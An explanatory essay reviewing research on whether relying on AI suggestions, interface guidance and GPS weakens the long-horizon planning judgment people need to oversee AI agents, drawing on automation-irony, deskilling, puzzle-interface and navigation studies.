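# Do AI suggestions weaken the long-term judgment needed to oversee AI?

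## The question and what would count as an answer

Many people now do part of their work with AI tools that suggest the next line of code, a reply to an email or a draft diagnosis, which they accept, change or reject. Many of them also supervise AI systems that carry out long tasks with little direction, and employers and legislators count on them to catch what goes wrong. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists what the law expects of human overseers, including watching for anomalies, interpreting the system's output and overriding it. People have long asked whether habitually taking a machine's suggestions weakens the judgment that pilots and plant operators need for such supervision, and more recently they have asked the same about office workers. Researchers have tested parts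 of this question, but nobody appears to have tested all of it by following habitual users of AI suggestions over months and then measuring how well they judge an AI agent's plans.

A software engineer spends the morning writing billing code with an assistant that suggests code in grey text ahead of her cursor every few seconds. She presses a key to accept each suggestion or types over it. After lunch, she has to approve or reject another tool's plan to move the company's customer records to a new database over the coming week. The tool would copy the tables on Monday, switch the website over on Wednesday, and delete the old copies on Thursday. Each step looks reasonable, but the script that sends the monthly invoices on Friday night still reads the old tables. Nobody will find out until the invoices fail, after the old records are gone.

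### Judging a step and judging a plan

The engineer's morning tool is a suggestion interface, which proposes the next step, answer or plan and leaves the person to accept, change or reject it. The afternoon tool is an AI agent, a system that carries out many steps toward a goal, using other software, with little direction on each step. Unlike a chatbot, an agent works in a loop, according to *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) by the AI company Anthropic. It plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs human input. In exceptional cases, a run can last more than a week. Anthropic also reports that its model Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In everyday use of the company's coding agent, the longest unsupervised sessions lasted more than forty minutes, according to Digital Watch's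 *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. In the afternoon, the engineer is the overseer, the person responsible for checking, correcting or stopping the agent.

The engineer would have caught the invoice problem by using long-horizon judgment, the ability to evaluate a plan by where it leads over many steps, including delayed and combined effects. This ability draws on look-ahead, the number of steps a person works out mentally before acting. She can judge a single step by comparing it with things that already exist, such as the file on the screen or a test result, but to judge the plan she has to imagine the system on Friday, after several changes that have not happened yet. The flaw comes from the combination of Thursday's deletion and a script that the plan never mentions. Even counting only conflicts between two steps of the same plan, a fifty-step plan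 has 1,225 pairs to check, and someone who approves the steps one at a time may never consider any of them.

Developers of agents already offer both step approval, in which the person permits or refuses each action as it comes up, and plan review, in which the person judges the whole plan before or during execution. Anthropic introduced a plan-review mode for its coding agent because users sometimes tuned out repeated requests for permission, and it found that users tend to most want to judge the overall strategy. According to xAI's *Plan mode* documentation, its agent shows a plan preview even when the user has set it to approve everything else automatically. Overseers therefore increasingly review whole plans, but wanting to judge plans doesn't mean they are good at it.

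### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic statement of this worry in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about control rooms in process plants but also uses examples from the flight deck. She observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Those tasks usually include taking over in abnormal conditions, when something has already gone wrong with the process and ordinary actions may not fix it. The operator therefore needs more skill and a lighter workload than average.

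That skill came from running the plant by hand. People retrieve knowledge efficiently when they use it often, and Bainbridge argued that an operator's working knowledge of a process develops only through use and feedback on whether it was effective. Classroom teaching without practice does not supply it. Operators also need short-lived knowledge of what the process is doing at the moment. Manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it. An operator who has only been watching and suddenly has to act starts with almost none of this knowledge. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which nobody could expect later generations to have. The most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may therefore need the largest investment in training.

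Bainbridge comes closest to describing a suggestion interface in a passage about computer advice. She wrote that an operator who follows a computer's advice reacts more slowly and in a less integrated way than one who generates the actions alone, and gets "no practice in being 'intelligent'". But she also cited a simulator study with mixed results. Pilots reported planning less deeply under autopilot when the conditions outside were abnormal, presumably because the autopilot was handling them, and planning more when the aircraft itself had an emergency, because the autopilot freed them to think.

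Bainbridge's paper argues from other people's studies and includes no experiment that follows operators as their judgment declines, but its argument has lasted well. In *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* (2012), Gordon Baxter and colleagues reviewed three technology-dependent domains and found the ironies still present, although the technology had become faster and more reliable. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley concluded that the original warnings still apply to AI, and that its focus on cognitive tasks adds new difficulties.

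It is less clear how far the argument applies to the engineer's morning. A plant operator watching dials has stopped doing the work, but an engineer who accepts and rejects suggestions still reads code and makes hundreds of small decisions a day, which may be enough practice. The disagreement is about whether practice at judging steps carries over to judging plans, so that a morning of suggestions trains the engineer for the afternoon. If it doesn't, the engineer is practising the wrong skill and may still feel well practised.

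Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025). The report describes a "paradox of supervision" in which using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it requires the coding skills that overuse may wear away. Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that overseeing itself degrades the overseer. Anthropic's interviews are self-reports from volunteers at the company that sells Claude. They establish that some engineers worry about losing these skills, while others said they did not worry or that the lost skills no longer mattered.

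Later research has named some of these ideas. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when available evidence shows it is wrong. A nurse shows this bias by giving the dose on the screen, calculated for an 80-kilogram patient, when the chart on the bed lists 50 kilograms. Situation awareness is knowing the current state of a process, what it means and what is likely to come next. An operator has all three parts if they see that a tank is 70% full, realise that a drain valve has stuck and expect an overflow in twenty minutes. Slides from the National Academies, which use Endsley's model, connect the two terms. With more automation, people look less at the underlying process and follow the machine's advice without checking the data behind it. They also understand less of what the automation is doing when it fails, so they intervene wrongly, late or not at all.

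Cognitive offloading means letting a tool do mental work one would otherwise do oneself, as when a manager asks a chatbot to outline a strategy paper and then fills in the paragraphs. Offloading is not harmful in itself, as Bainbridge's pilots show, but it matters here because people now offload planning. In Anthropic's internal records, the share of coding-agent sessions involving design or planning rose from 1.0% to 9.9% between February and August 2025.

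### Three possible harms

"AI weakens judgment" can mean several things, and the evidence for one of them is often no evidence for another.

The mildest possible harm is that people think less while the tool is on. The engineer could have found the invoice problem but did not look, because the plan arrived finished and well formatted. To show this, a researcher can randomly assign people to work with or without the tool and record how long they wait before acting, how many alternatives they consider, and whether they notice a planted flaw during the task. The researcher does not have to take the tool away afterwards. If this were the only harm, it would end when the tool was turned off, and a better interface might fix it.

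Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, points out that each act of delegation may be reasonable even though together they erode the skill. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, describes accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade and, when they no longer had it, had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. To demonstrate deskilling firmly, a study needs to measure people's skill before the tool arrives and again after a period of use, and compare them with similar people who kept practising. Without that comparison, other changes can be mistaken for lost skill. Endoscopists in Poland found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they had an AI detection tool, and in 22.4% of those they performed without it after it was introduced. But the patients in the two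 periods differed in ways that affect detection, which is one of several objections that *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists.

A before-and-after comparison can't detect a failure to form a skill. A junior engineer who has used AI suggestions since the first day of work may never have learned to plan a migration, but the comparison would show no decline and quite possibly some improvement. Detecting the failure requires a comparison with similar learners who worked without the tool. Lenharo reports a trial that Anthropic framed around whether offloading stops people from growing their skills on the job. In it, 52 software engineers did a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant, and then took a quiz on what they had learnt. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. A quiz straight after one task can show that the AI group learnt less from that task, but it can't show what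 happens over a career.

### What an unassisted test can and cannot show

Deskilling and failure to form skill are claims about what a person can do alone, so they have to be tested without the tool. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) uses Y for the immediate output, such as the plan somebody hands in while using an assistant. K₀ and K₁ are what the person can do without the tool before and after a period of use, including after a delay and on unfamiliar problems. The change in capability is ΔK = K₁ − K₀. Deskilling is then a negative ΔK, caused by disuse, in someone who started with a high K₀. Failure to form skill is a ΔK smaller than the person would have had without the tool, even if it is above zero. Both require an estimate of ΔK with the tool minus ΔK without it.

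Y cannot measure any of this, because it combines the person's contribution with the machine's. An engineer who is getting worse at planning may still submit better plans every year if the assistant improves faster than the engineer declines.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, and their first experiment shows how easily such a test can mislead. People recruited online worked through 12 fraction problems, some with a GPT-5 sidebar preloaded with the answers. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone tried the same three further problems. The AI group solved 57% of them and the control group 74%. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12, and weak participants with the AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers, so the AI group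 may have kept more of them. For the second experiment, the researchers screened people with an unassisted pretest and gave the control group a sidebar of worked solutions that disappeared at the same moment as the AI. The AI group solved 71% and the control group 77%, a smaller gap but still larger than chance would easily explain.

Even that cleaner gap has more than one possible explanation. The control group had more practice at working the problems out, and the AI group may have been less willing to try. Fifteen minutes with a chatbot is unlikely to have made anyone forget school arithmetic. Liu and colleagues could partly separate effort from ability because wrong answers carried no penalty, so skipping a problem was a sign of giving up. The AI group skipped more often in the first experiment (20% against 11%), but in the second the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

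Self-selection can also bias the results. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a study that tested people on logic puzzles before, during and after a phase in which they could ask an AI for help. Afterwards, those who had never asked solved 3.86 puzzle items a minute unaided, compared with 3.42 for those who had asked. The people who asked may have been slower from the start, so the researchers randomised the cost of asking and modelled initial ability separately.

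An overseer who can judge an agent's plan only by consulting the same agent adds no independent check. This weakens the objection that testing people without AI is artificial because overseers will have AI help too. One engineer in Anthropic's interviews took roughly that view, saying that the old skills could come back if needed and were not needed. That may be right for much routine work. If a different AI assists with oversight, the test that matters is how well the person and that AI together catch the agent's mistaken plans. An unassisted test measures the person's contribution.

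### What existing studies measure

A direct answer would need a study that measures people's ability to judge plans, then follows them through months of heavy or light use of AI suggestions. The study would then test them twice, once alone on new plans and once as supervisors of an agent whose plan has a flaw that only shows up later. Fan reviewed research on learning with AI and found no design that links records of people's use of a general-purpose assistant to their later unassisted performance at any meaningful scale. Even that design would not fully answer the question, because it would not test supervision.

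Most of the available studies measure abilities related to long-term judgment rather than the judgment itself. Fractions, reading comprehension and quizzes on a coding task are quite different from judging a week-long plan, and logic puzzles are only a little closer. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) follows AI users over three waves and reports that they became less competent at verification, but its figures measure participants' confidence. In the last wave, confidence on complex tasks was 63.6% for solving them independently and 59.1% for verifying the AI's help. Records from Anthropic's coding agent, summarised by Digital Watch, show that experienced users approve fewer single steps and interrupt more often when something seems unusual. This could reflect sharper judgment or harder tasks, and the records do not show whether the interruptions were the right ones.

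Studies of agent oversight mostly test whether people spot errors in finished work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but did not make their verdicts meaningfully more accurate.

The closest study to the missing one is *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026). In it, 36 people used a coding agent on six short Python tasks each, and in two of the six the agent's code contained a defect that passed the supplied checks. Participants caught and fixed 28 of 71 such defects. Success was related to self-rated skill in Python, from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers, but not to experience with AI agents. This fits Bainbridge's view that supervision draws on skill at the underlying work, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced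 programmers. A bug in one function is also much smaller than a flawed plan. Participants reported their experience only once, so the data cannot show whether frequent users of agents had previously been better at catching defects.

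## Why people plan less when the interface guides each step

People can think less while a tool is on even if they haven't lost any ability. Looking ahead takes effort, and people have less reason to do it when they expect the next step to be right.

### When looking ahead is worth the effort

Suppose the engineer is about to change a billing function and could spend two minutes tracing what the change will affect. If she skips this, there is a 0.3 chance that she makes a mistake and needs ten minutes to fix it. Skipping therefore costs her 0.3 × 10 = 3 minutes on average, while looking ahead costs 2, so she looks ahead. In general, it pays to look ahead when

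p × C > E

where p is the chance of an error that looking ahead would prevent, C is the cost of that error and E is the effort of looking.

Now suppose the assistant suggests the change in grey text, and she puts the chance of a mistake at 0.1. Skipping the check would lose her 0.1 × 10 = 1 minute on average, while checking takes 2 minutes, so she accepts the suggestion without checking. If her figures are right, this is good judgment.

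But the mistake may take 40 minutes to fix, ten today and thirty next month, when a colleague has to untangle the invoices. Skipping then loses 0.1 × 40 = 4 minutes on average, so she should have looked ahead after all. Her reasoning was sensible, but she left out the colleague's thirty minutes, and she may never learn to include them because they come later and fall to someone else. If a mistake takes ten minutes to fix, she can stop checking once the error rate falls below 20%, but if it takes forty, the rate has to fall below 5%. A tool that cuts errors from 30% to 10% meets only the first threshold.

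Her estimate of p may also be wrong, because she acts on how reliable she believes the tool is. A suggestion can raise or lower E. Checking a finished proposal may take less work than inventing one, or more if she has to reconstruct why the tool proposed it.

In *Paying the price works* (2013), Morgan and Patrick explain their experiments with the psychological theory of soft constraints, which holds that people choose between small routines by how much time each saves on the immediate step, rather than over the whole task. Differences of a third of a second to three seconds are enough to change the choice. If people decide whether to plan in the same way, a drawback that appears next month is unlikely to affect the decision. However, much of the evidence for the theory comes from tasks such as copying a pattern of coloured blocks, and it may not hold for more deliberate decisions.

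### Making moves more expensive

If this account is right, people should plan more when moves take more time or effort, or when mistakes are harder to correct, even if the problem stays the same. O'Hara and Payne (1999) tested this in three experiments in *Planning and the user interface*. In the first, they made moves in a puzzle harder to undo. In the second, people solved the eight-puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide around a three-by-three frame with one gap, and the computer locked for a while after every move. The third used a similar delay in an office administration task. These changes led people to plan more and reach the solution in fewer steps, in both the puzzles and the office task.

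The same two researchers had published a related experiment in 1998, which Morgan and Patrick summarise. Some participants made each move in the eight-puzzle with a single key press, and others had to type a command. Those who typed paused longer between moves, showed more planning when they thought aloud, and needed fewer moves. Most suggestion interfaces are at the low-effort end of this range. The engineer accepts a line with one key and can delete it almost as easily, so a wrong step seems to have almost no consequences.

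Whether extra time or effort improves planning depends on which step requires it. In *Planning with Information Access Costs in Mind*, Waldron, Patrick and colleagues (2006) asked 72 students to rearrange ten coloured blocks on a grid to match a target pattern. When students had to type each move, which took about 2.5 seconds longer than pressing an arrow key, they needed 35.8 moves per problem instead of 44.6, though they took more time overall. But when the researchers hid the target and made students wait 2.5 seconds to see it, the number of moves rose from 38.0 to 42.4. The delay led students to look at the target about five times per problem instead of 49 and to rely on memory for more than it could hold. They also declared the pattern finished more often when it was not.

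A delay of the same length had the opposite effect when there was less to remember. Morgan and Patrick used the Tower of Hanoi, in which people move disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. They gave 36 students problems with four disks, each solvable in 15 moves. Students who could always see the goal took 22.7 moves on average, and those who had to wait 2.5 seconds each time they looked at it took 18.2. The second group thought for longer before the first move (11.2 seconds against 7.7) and solved half of the problems perfectly, compared with 13% in the first group, but was no slower overall. A third group only had to move the mouse to uncover the goal, which took about half a second, and did no better than those who could always see it. In a second experiment, with 54 students, the researchers interrupted people for ten seconds in the middle of a problem.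 After the interruption, those who had worked with the delay needed fewer moves to finish than those who could always see the goal.

These results fit the cost-benefit account, but they don't show that the students who planned less were making a mistake. They finished just as quickly, and nobody had asked them to save moves. Using fewer moves matters when each move has consequences, such as deleting a table of customer records.

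Chambers (2006), in his Cardiff University doctoral thesis *Interfaces to Encourage Look-ahead*, tried to measure look-ahead directly. In his first experiment, requiring people to specify three moves in advance on the eight-puzzle did not improve their performance and may have made it worse. When he then used a scoreboard to reward planning further ahead, people solved problems more efficiently than a control group in the same total time. People who repeatedly solved the same puzzle from the same starting position came to look about 11 steps ahead, compared with only about four when each puzzle began from a new position. Sliding a tile is not comparable to a step in a database migration, but the gap suggests that much of what looks like long-range planning is memory of a familiar route. An overseer judging an unfamiliar plan would have less of that memory to use.

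Chambers also slowed the computer's responses in a puzzle about pouring water between jars. People performed better, but the delay had less effect than his other changes, apparently because people adapted to it.

### The Balls and Boxes experiment

In most of these experiments, researchers made a task more awkward, and people often responded by planning more. Suggestion interfaces instead make each step easier to get right. *The role of interface style in planning during problem solving* (2005), by van Nimwegen, van Oostendorp and Tabachneck-Schijf at Utrecht University, examines how this affects planning.

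Their puzzle, Balls and Boxes, is a disguised version of the missionaries and cannibals river-crossing problem. The player moves blue and yellow balls from one box to another in a dish that holds only a few at a time, and blue balls may never outnumber yellow ones in the dish or in a box. At one point, the player has to make a move that seems to lead away from the goal, and several paths reach dead ends where the player has to backtrack.

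In the guided version, the buttons for forbidden moves turned grey and stopped working, as "paste" does in a word processor when there is nothing to paste. In the unguided version, all the buttons stayed coloured, and clicking a forbidden move did nothing. Neither version showed which permitted moves led towards the solution. The researchers told everyone to work out the rules for themselves.

The researchers randomly assigned 32 students to the two versions and split each group by instruction, with eight students in each of the four combinations. Half of each group were told to solve the puzzles as fast as possible and that mistakes were not a problem. The other half were told to find economical solutions, think hard and plan carefully. Everyone solved seven puzzles in about half an hour, and the number of balls of each colour rose from three in the first puzzle to five in the last.

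Neither the guidance nor the instruction to plan or hurry affected how long the students took or how many puzzles they solved, so the researchers counted each student's moves beyond the shortest possible solution as a sign of poor planning. In the unguided group, students asked to plan made fewer extra moves than those asked to hurry, and on the smallest puzzles they attempted about half as many forbidden moves (82 against 164). In the guided group, the instruction made no difference. Among students asked to plan, those without guidance rated their own planning at 3.38 out of 5, and those with guidance rated theirs at 2.38.

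Afterwards, the students answered three questions about the crucial rules. The unguided group averaged 1.95 correct answers and the guided group 1.0, regardless of the instruction they had received. For half an hour, the software had prevented the guided students from breaking the rules, yet many could not say what the rules were.

If the same thing happens at work, telling staff to review AI suggestions carefully may help less than employers expect. But the evidence that guidance makes people less responsive to such instructions is weak. The test of whether guidance changed the effect of the instruction gave a p-value of 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The comparison within the unguided group reached 0.03 only because the researchers used a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.07. The advantage in moves also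 appeared only on the smallest puzzles, which everyone solved first, and was gone by the time the students reached the larger ones. The evidence for the difference in rule knowledge is stronger, partly because the same team had found it before.

### What happened when the guidance stopped

The three researchers described that earlier experiment in *Can more help be worse?* (2004). They had 30 students solve the puzzle nine times, this time letting them look up the rules whenever they liked. Both groups again learned to solve it equally well. On a multiple-choice question about the central rule, everyone in the unguided group chose the right answer, but only 60% of the guided group did.

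The students also looked at pictures of the puzzle in various positions and judged whether particular moves would lead to the solution, and why. This is closer to judging a plan than reciting a rule is. On average, the unguided students answered 6.2 of the seven questions correctly and the guided students 5.8, a difference that chance could easily explain. The guided students could recognize good moves, at least for positions they could see, even though they couldn't state the rule behind them.

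Eight months later, the researchers retested 14 of the students, seven from each group, all on the unguided version. Those who had learned without guidance took 432 seconds on average to solve the puzzle for the first time, compared with 778 for those who had learned with it. After that first success, the groups performed equally well. They then had eight minutes with an actual missionaries-and-cannibals puzzle, which looked different and ran in the opposite direction. The unguided learners solved it 4.14 times on average and the guided learners 1.43 times.

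An effect that lasts eight months after perhaps an hour of puzzles would be remarkable, but seven people per group are too few to establish it. The difference in time to the first solution depends on another one-sided test. The guided learners also had to use an unfamiliar interface, while the others used the same one as before. That objection doesn't apply to the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, whose interface was new to both groups. *Does context sensitivity in the interface help?*, another paper on the same experiment, mentions a third puzzle, about wolves and sheep, on which the groups did equally well.

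The same paper includes an early test of interruption, in which students did an unrelated task for ten minutes before the last three puzzles of the original session. Guided students averaged 6.47 dead ends before the break and 7.73 after it, while unguided students averaged 3.40 before and 1.47 after. The difference was not statistically significant because guided students varied so much, and the paper describes the work as a pilot study. In later experiments in the same series, a severe interruption set back people who used a guided interface but did not affect the others.

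van Nimwegen and van Oostendorp (2009), in *The questionable impact of an assisting interface on performance in transfer situations*, switched people between versions partway through. Those who moved from the unguided version to the guided one solved problems as efficiently as before. Those who went the other way became less efficient, and people who met a new task without guidance after working with it did worse than any other combination. This resembles what happens when an assistant goes down or an agent hands back control in a situation it can't deal with. As with the unassisted tests of AI users, though, the drop came straight after the switch, so it could reflect a habit of waiting for cues as much as missing knowledge.

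### A more realistic planning task

The Utrecht researchers conceded that their puzzle was unrealistic and that nobody should expect the results to carry over to realistic tasks. In *Performance in a planning task*, van Nimwegen and Burgos built a more realistic test, an application for scheduling speakers at a conference. Each speaker needed one or two hours, a room big enough for the expected audience and, in some cases, a projector. In the guided version, clicking on a speaker turned all the permissible slots green. In the unguided version, people had to work out for themselves which rooms met the requirements.

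A slot that the rules allowed could still be a bad choice. Someone who assigned a small talk to the only large room with a projector might not notice the mistake until several speakers later, when no suitable room was left for the keynote. The engineer's migration plan has the same kind of flaw.

All 43 participants finished the five schedules, in about the same total time with either version. With the green slots, they made their first move after an average of 15.3 seconds, against 19.8 seconds without them. They also made more unnecessary moves (4.27 against 2.46) and more often picked up a speaker, changed their minds and put the speaker back. Before the task, participants filled in a questionnaire about how much they enjoyed effortful thinking. High scorers did not plan noticeably more than the others, but nearly all the participants were students with high scores, so a difference would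 have been hard to detect.

This is the best evidence in the series that guidance makes people look ahead less, because the task resembles office work, the groups are larger, and people had a clear reason to think several steps ahead. One explanation is the cost-benefit account. The green slots removed the risk of choosing a forbidden slot but not the risk of choosing a bad one, and people who started sooner acted as if the help covered both. Another possible explanation is that the unguided participants had to study the rooms and requirements before they could place anyone, and may have noticed the conflicts along the way without deciding to plan. In that case, guidance does harm by removing an occasion to learn about the problem, and warning people to think harder would not restore it.

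### When displayed information makes a problem easier

Other researchers had found that displaying information helps people solve problems. In *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, Zhang and Norman (1994) used versions of the Tower of Hanoi that had the same underlying structure but differed in how many rules people had to remember. In some versions, people memorised the rules from written instructions. In others, the researchers built rules into the objects, so people could see or feel which moves were possible. One version used cups of coffee, and breaking a certain rule would have spilled the coffee. As van Nimwegen and colleagues summarise the finding, the more of a problem's rules are displayed, the easier it is to solve.

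Van Nimwegen's team expected at least some of this benefit while people were still learning the puzzle, but never found it. One likely reason is that the tasks made different demands on memory. People who have to remember several arbitrary rules have little attention left for planning, and displaying the rules frees some of it. The students in Waldron's experiment had the same difficulty when the target was hidden and they tried to remember the positions of ten blocks. Balls and Boxes has only one difficult rule, so the grey buttons could do little to reduce the load on memory and mainly gave people less reason to think.

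Zhang and Norman studied how hard a problem is while the display is there, whereas van Nimwegen's team found drawbacks mostly in the route people took, what they could explain afterwards and how they coped without the display. An interface can make a problem easier and still leave the user less prepared for later ones. What the tool displays therefore matters for an overseer. A list of every script that reads the old customer tables would spare the engineer a search she might not complete, and she would still have to judge the plan herself.

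### From permitted moves to recommended ones

Grey buttons and green slots show which moves the rules allow. An AI assistant recommends a particular move, often a good one, so its effect on planning could be larger or smaller than the effect in these experiments. It could be larger because the assistant also takes over the choice among permitted moves, which van Nimwegen's participants always had to make themselves. But a good recommendation also makes a mistake less likely, so a person who stops planning is more often right to do so. The remaining errors may be harder to notice by looking only at the recommended step.

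The experiments also leave part of the cost-benefit account untested. A wrong move wasted participants' time or led to a dead end within minutes, and the studies show fairly well that people plan more when such consequences are worse. None of the studies included consequences that came a month later or fell on somebody else. It is plausible that people leave those out of the decision, but here that is an assumption. Satellite navigation is closer to an AI assistant in one respect, because it tells the driver which turn to take.

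## What turn-by-turn navigation does to planning and spatial memory

Satellite navigation is probably the most widely used tool that guides people step by step. The driver enters a destination, and the device works out a route and gives her one turn at a time. She can ignore an instruction, as the engineer can ignore the grey text. But the instructions are usually right, and she can follow them without knowing the reason for the route.

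The driver picks the destination herself and usually finds out within minutes if she has gone wrong, whereas the engineer may not learn of a mistake until the invoices fail. The driver also has less to judge, because she rarely has an alternative to "turn left" in mind, while the engineer at least reads the code before accepting it. Navigation therefore probably takes away more practice than a coding assistant does.

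Navigation researchers mostly measure how well people remember places and find their way through them. These abilities are much narrower than long-term judgment, but people need them to judge a route. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, give the example of the Inuit, who traditionally find their way by wind, snowdrifts and the stars. In parts of northern Canada, the most direct route on a GPS device is rarely the best one, because the device doesn't account for safety. Someone who knows the area can reject the whole route even if no single turn looks wrong.

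### What people remember of a guided route

In 2008, Toru Ishikawa and colleagues compared people who found their way by GPS, by paper map and from experience. *Don’t ditch your paper maps just yet* (Jarrett, 2008) describes how 66 people walked six short city routes with three turns each. Twenty-two had a mobile phone with GPS, 23 had a map on a sheet of A4, and 21 went along each route with a researcher before walking it alone. At each destination, participants estimated the direction of the starting point and drew the route.

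The GPS group walked further and stopped more often than either other group. They also walked more slowly, made larger errors of direction and drew less accurate sketches than the people who already knew the routes. Jarrett writes that their sketches were also worse than the map users'. However, *GPS versus maps versus direct experience* (Nova, 2008) quotes the study's abstract at length, and the abstract gives that result only for the comparison with direct experience. That comparison is also a little unfair to the GPS group, because the experienced group had seen each route twice.

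Ishikawa's team thought people might have been unfamiliar with the device, and that its small screen could not always show their position and the destination together. They also suspected people looked at the screen instead of the street. Unfamiliarity should matter much less now. Later results are more mixed. *GPS use and navigation ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024) reviews 23 studies, including a 2019 experiment by Ishikawa in which people used both a GPS device and a paper map. People again took longer and walked further with GPS, but they estimated directions equally well with either.

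Most of the other experiments in the review found that GPS helps people reach their destination. In a 2012 study by Münzer and colleagues, people who followed route instructions made fewer wayfinding errors than people with a map or a compass-like aid, but they learned less about the layout of the place.

Six experiments in the review tested what people knew about their surroundings after navigating with GPS or by other means. GPS users did worse in two, better in two, and about the same in the other two. The two favourable results are weaker evidence than they seem, because in one, people could still use the GPS during the test, and in the other, GPS users drew more paths on their maps but no more landmarks than people who had asked for directions. So guidance can, but does not always, leave people knowing less about where they have been.

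### Brain activity while people plan and while they follow

People may remember less about a route because they were looking at a screen, so weaker memory does not prove that they planned less. In *Hippocampal and prefrontal processing of network topology to simulate the future*, Javadi, Emo and colleagues (2017) looked for signs of planning in the brain. They taught 24 people the layout of Soho, a dense part of central London, with study materials and a two-hour tour. The next day, the participants lay in a brain scanner and watched ten films shot at walking pace along routes they had not walked before.

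In five of the films, participants had to find their own way. They saw a photograph of a destination, and before each junction they pressed a button to show which direction was shortest. They chose correctly about 80% of the time. After each choice, the film continued along a fixed route, which sometimes turned the wrong way, so they had to plan again.

The researchers counted the other streets connected to each stretch of street. When people entered a new street, activity in the right posterior hippocampus, part of a region important for spatial memory, rose or fell with the change in that number. People could rarely see all the connecting streets, so the researchers infer that participants were recalling the layout from memory.

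The researchers estimated how much planning each detour required by adding up the connections of all the streets that met at the next junction. If three streets met there and connected to three, four and five others, the score would be 12. At detours, activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, rose with this score. When the researchers also counted streets one junction further on, they found no such relationship. This is consistent with people checking the options just past the next junction before considering anything beyond it.

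In the other five films, participants were told not to navigate and which button to press, and neither relationship appeared. The researchers compared the two kinds of film directly and found that both relationships were significantly stronger when people were finding their own way.

Nobody in this experiment used GPS, and a driver with a navigation device can still think about where she is. Unsurprisingly, people who were asked not to navigate showed fewer signs of navigating. But the experiment also showed that knowing the streets and moving through them did not produce these signs automatically. Dahmani and Bohbot describe the result as lower hippocampal activity under instruction, but Javadi and colleagues report that the activity no longer followed the street layout. Their evidence for the prefrontal effect is weaker, because it comes from fewer events and a less strict statistical threshold.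 The scans support the mildest of the possible harms, less planning while the guidance is on, but they did not measure the effects of years of guidance.

### Habitual use and the three-year follow-up

Dahmani and Bohbot tested whether heavy GPS users navigate worse without it. They recruited 50 people aged 19 to 35 who drove in Montreal at least four days a week. They estimated each person's lifetime hours of GPS use and had the participants explore two virtual mazes.

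In one maze, twelve paths led away from a central platform, with mountains, pyramids and other landmarks in the distance. Participants saw the paths in neighbouring pairs and learned which path in each pair held an object. They could memorise a response, such as "go left when I see the pyramids", or learn where the path lay in relation to the landmarks. The researchers then paired the paths differently, so that the correct path might now be on the other side. People who relied on a memorised response could then go the wrong way, while those who knew where the path lay could still find it.

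People with more lifetime hours of GPS did slightly worse on the first trial after this change. In the other maze, they noticed fewer landmarks and drew less accurate maps. The correlations were between −0.20 and −0.26, so GPS hours accounted for about 4% to 7% of the differences between people. Six of the eleven measures showed no reliable relationship with lifetime hours.

About three years later, the researchers invited everyone back. They had not planned a follow-up, and many participants had moved away or were unreachable, so only 13 returned. Those who had used GPS for more hours in the meantime tended to have declined more, or improved less, on map drawing (a correlation of −0.52) and on the second trial with re-paired paths (−0.68). These correlations are large, but with 13 people they are very imprecise, and the interval around the second runs from −0.91 to −0.10. On the first re-paired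 trial, where heavy users had done worse in the original sample, the correlation was 0.05. The paper's title states the harm as a fact, but Dahmani and Bohbot warn against strong conclusions.

### Do weak navigators simply use GPS more?

Dahmani and Bohbot doubt that heavy GPS users navigate worse simply because people who get lost easily use GPS more. If that were the reason, they argue, heavy users should have rated their own sense of direction lower, and they did not (the correlation was 0.07).

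This argument assumes that people know how well they navigate, and in this study they mostly did not. In the first maze, people who rated their sense of direction highly learned faster but made more errors once the paths were re-paired. In the second, the ratings were unrelated to performance. Self-ratings this inaccurate can't rule out that weaker navigators used GPS more.

Miola and colleagues combined results from 18 studies. GPS use correlated at −0.18 with knowledge of the surroundings and −0.25 with self-rated sense of direction. For wayfinding, the estimate was 0.07, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.41, so GPS use could harm wayfinding, help it or do neither. They judged 69% of the studies they reviewed to have a moderate or high risk of bias.

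All five studies in their review that correlated GPS use with knowledge of the surroundings found that heavier users knew less, whereas the six experiments that compared GPS with an alternative were evenly split. This pattern suggests that weak navigators choose to use GPS more. It would also appear if harm took years to build up, because an experiment usually lasts an hour or two. Miola and colleagues think both are true, and that people with weak spatial skills turn to GPS, which weakens those skills further.

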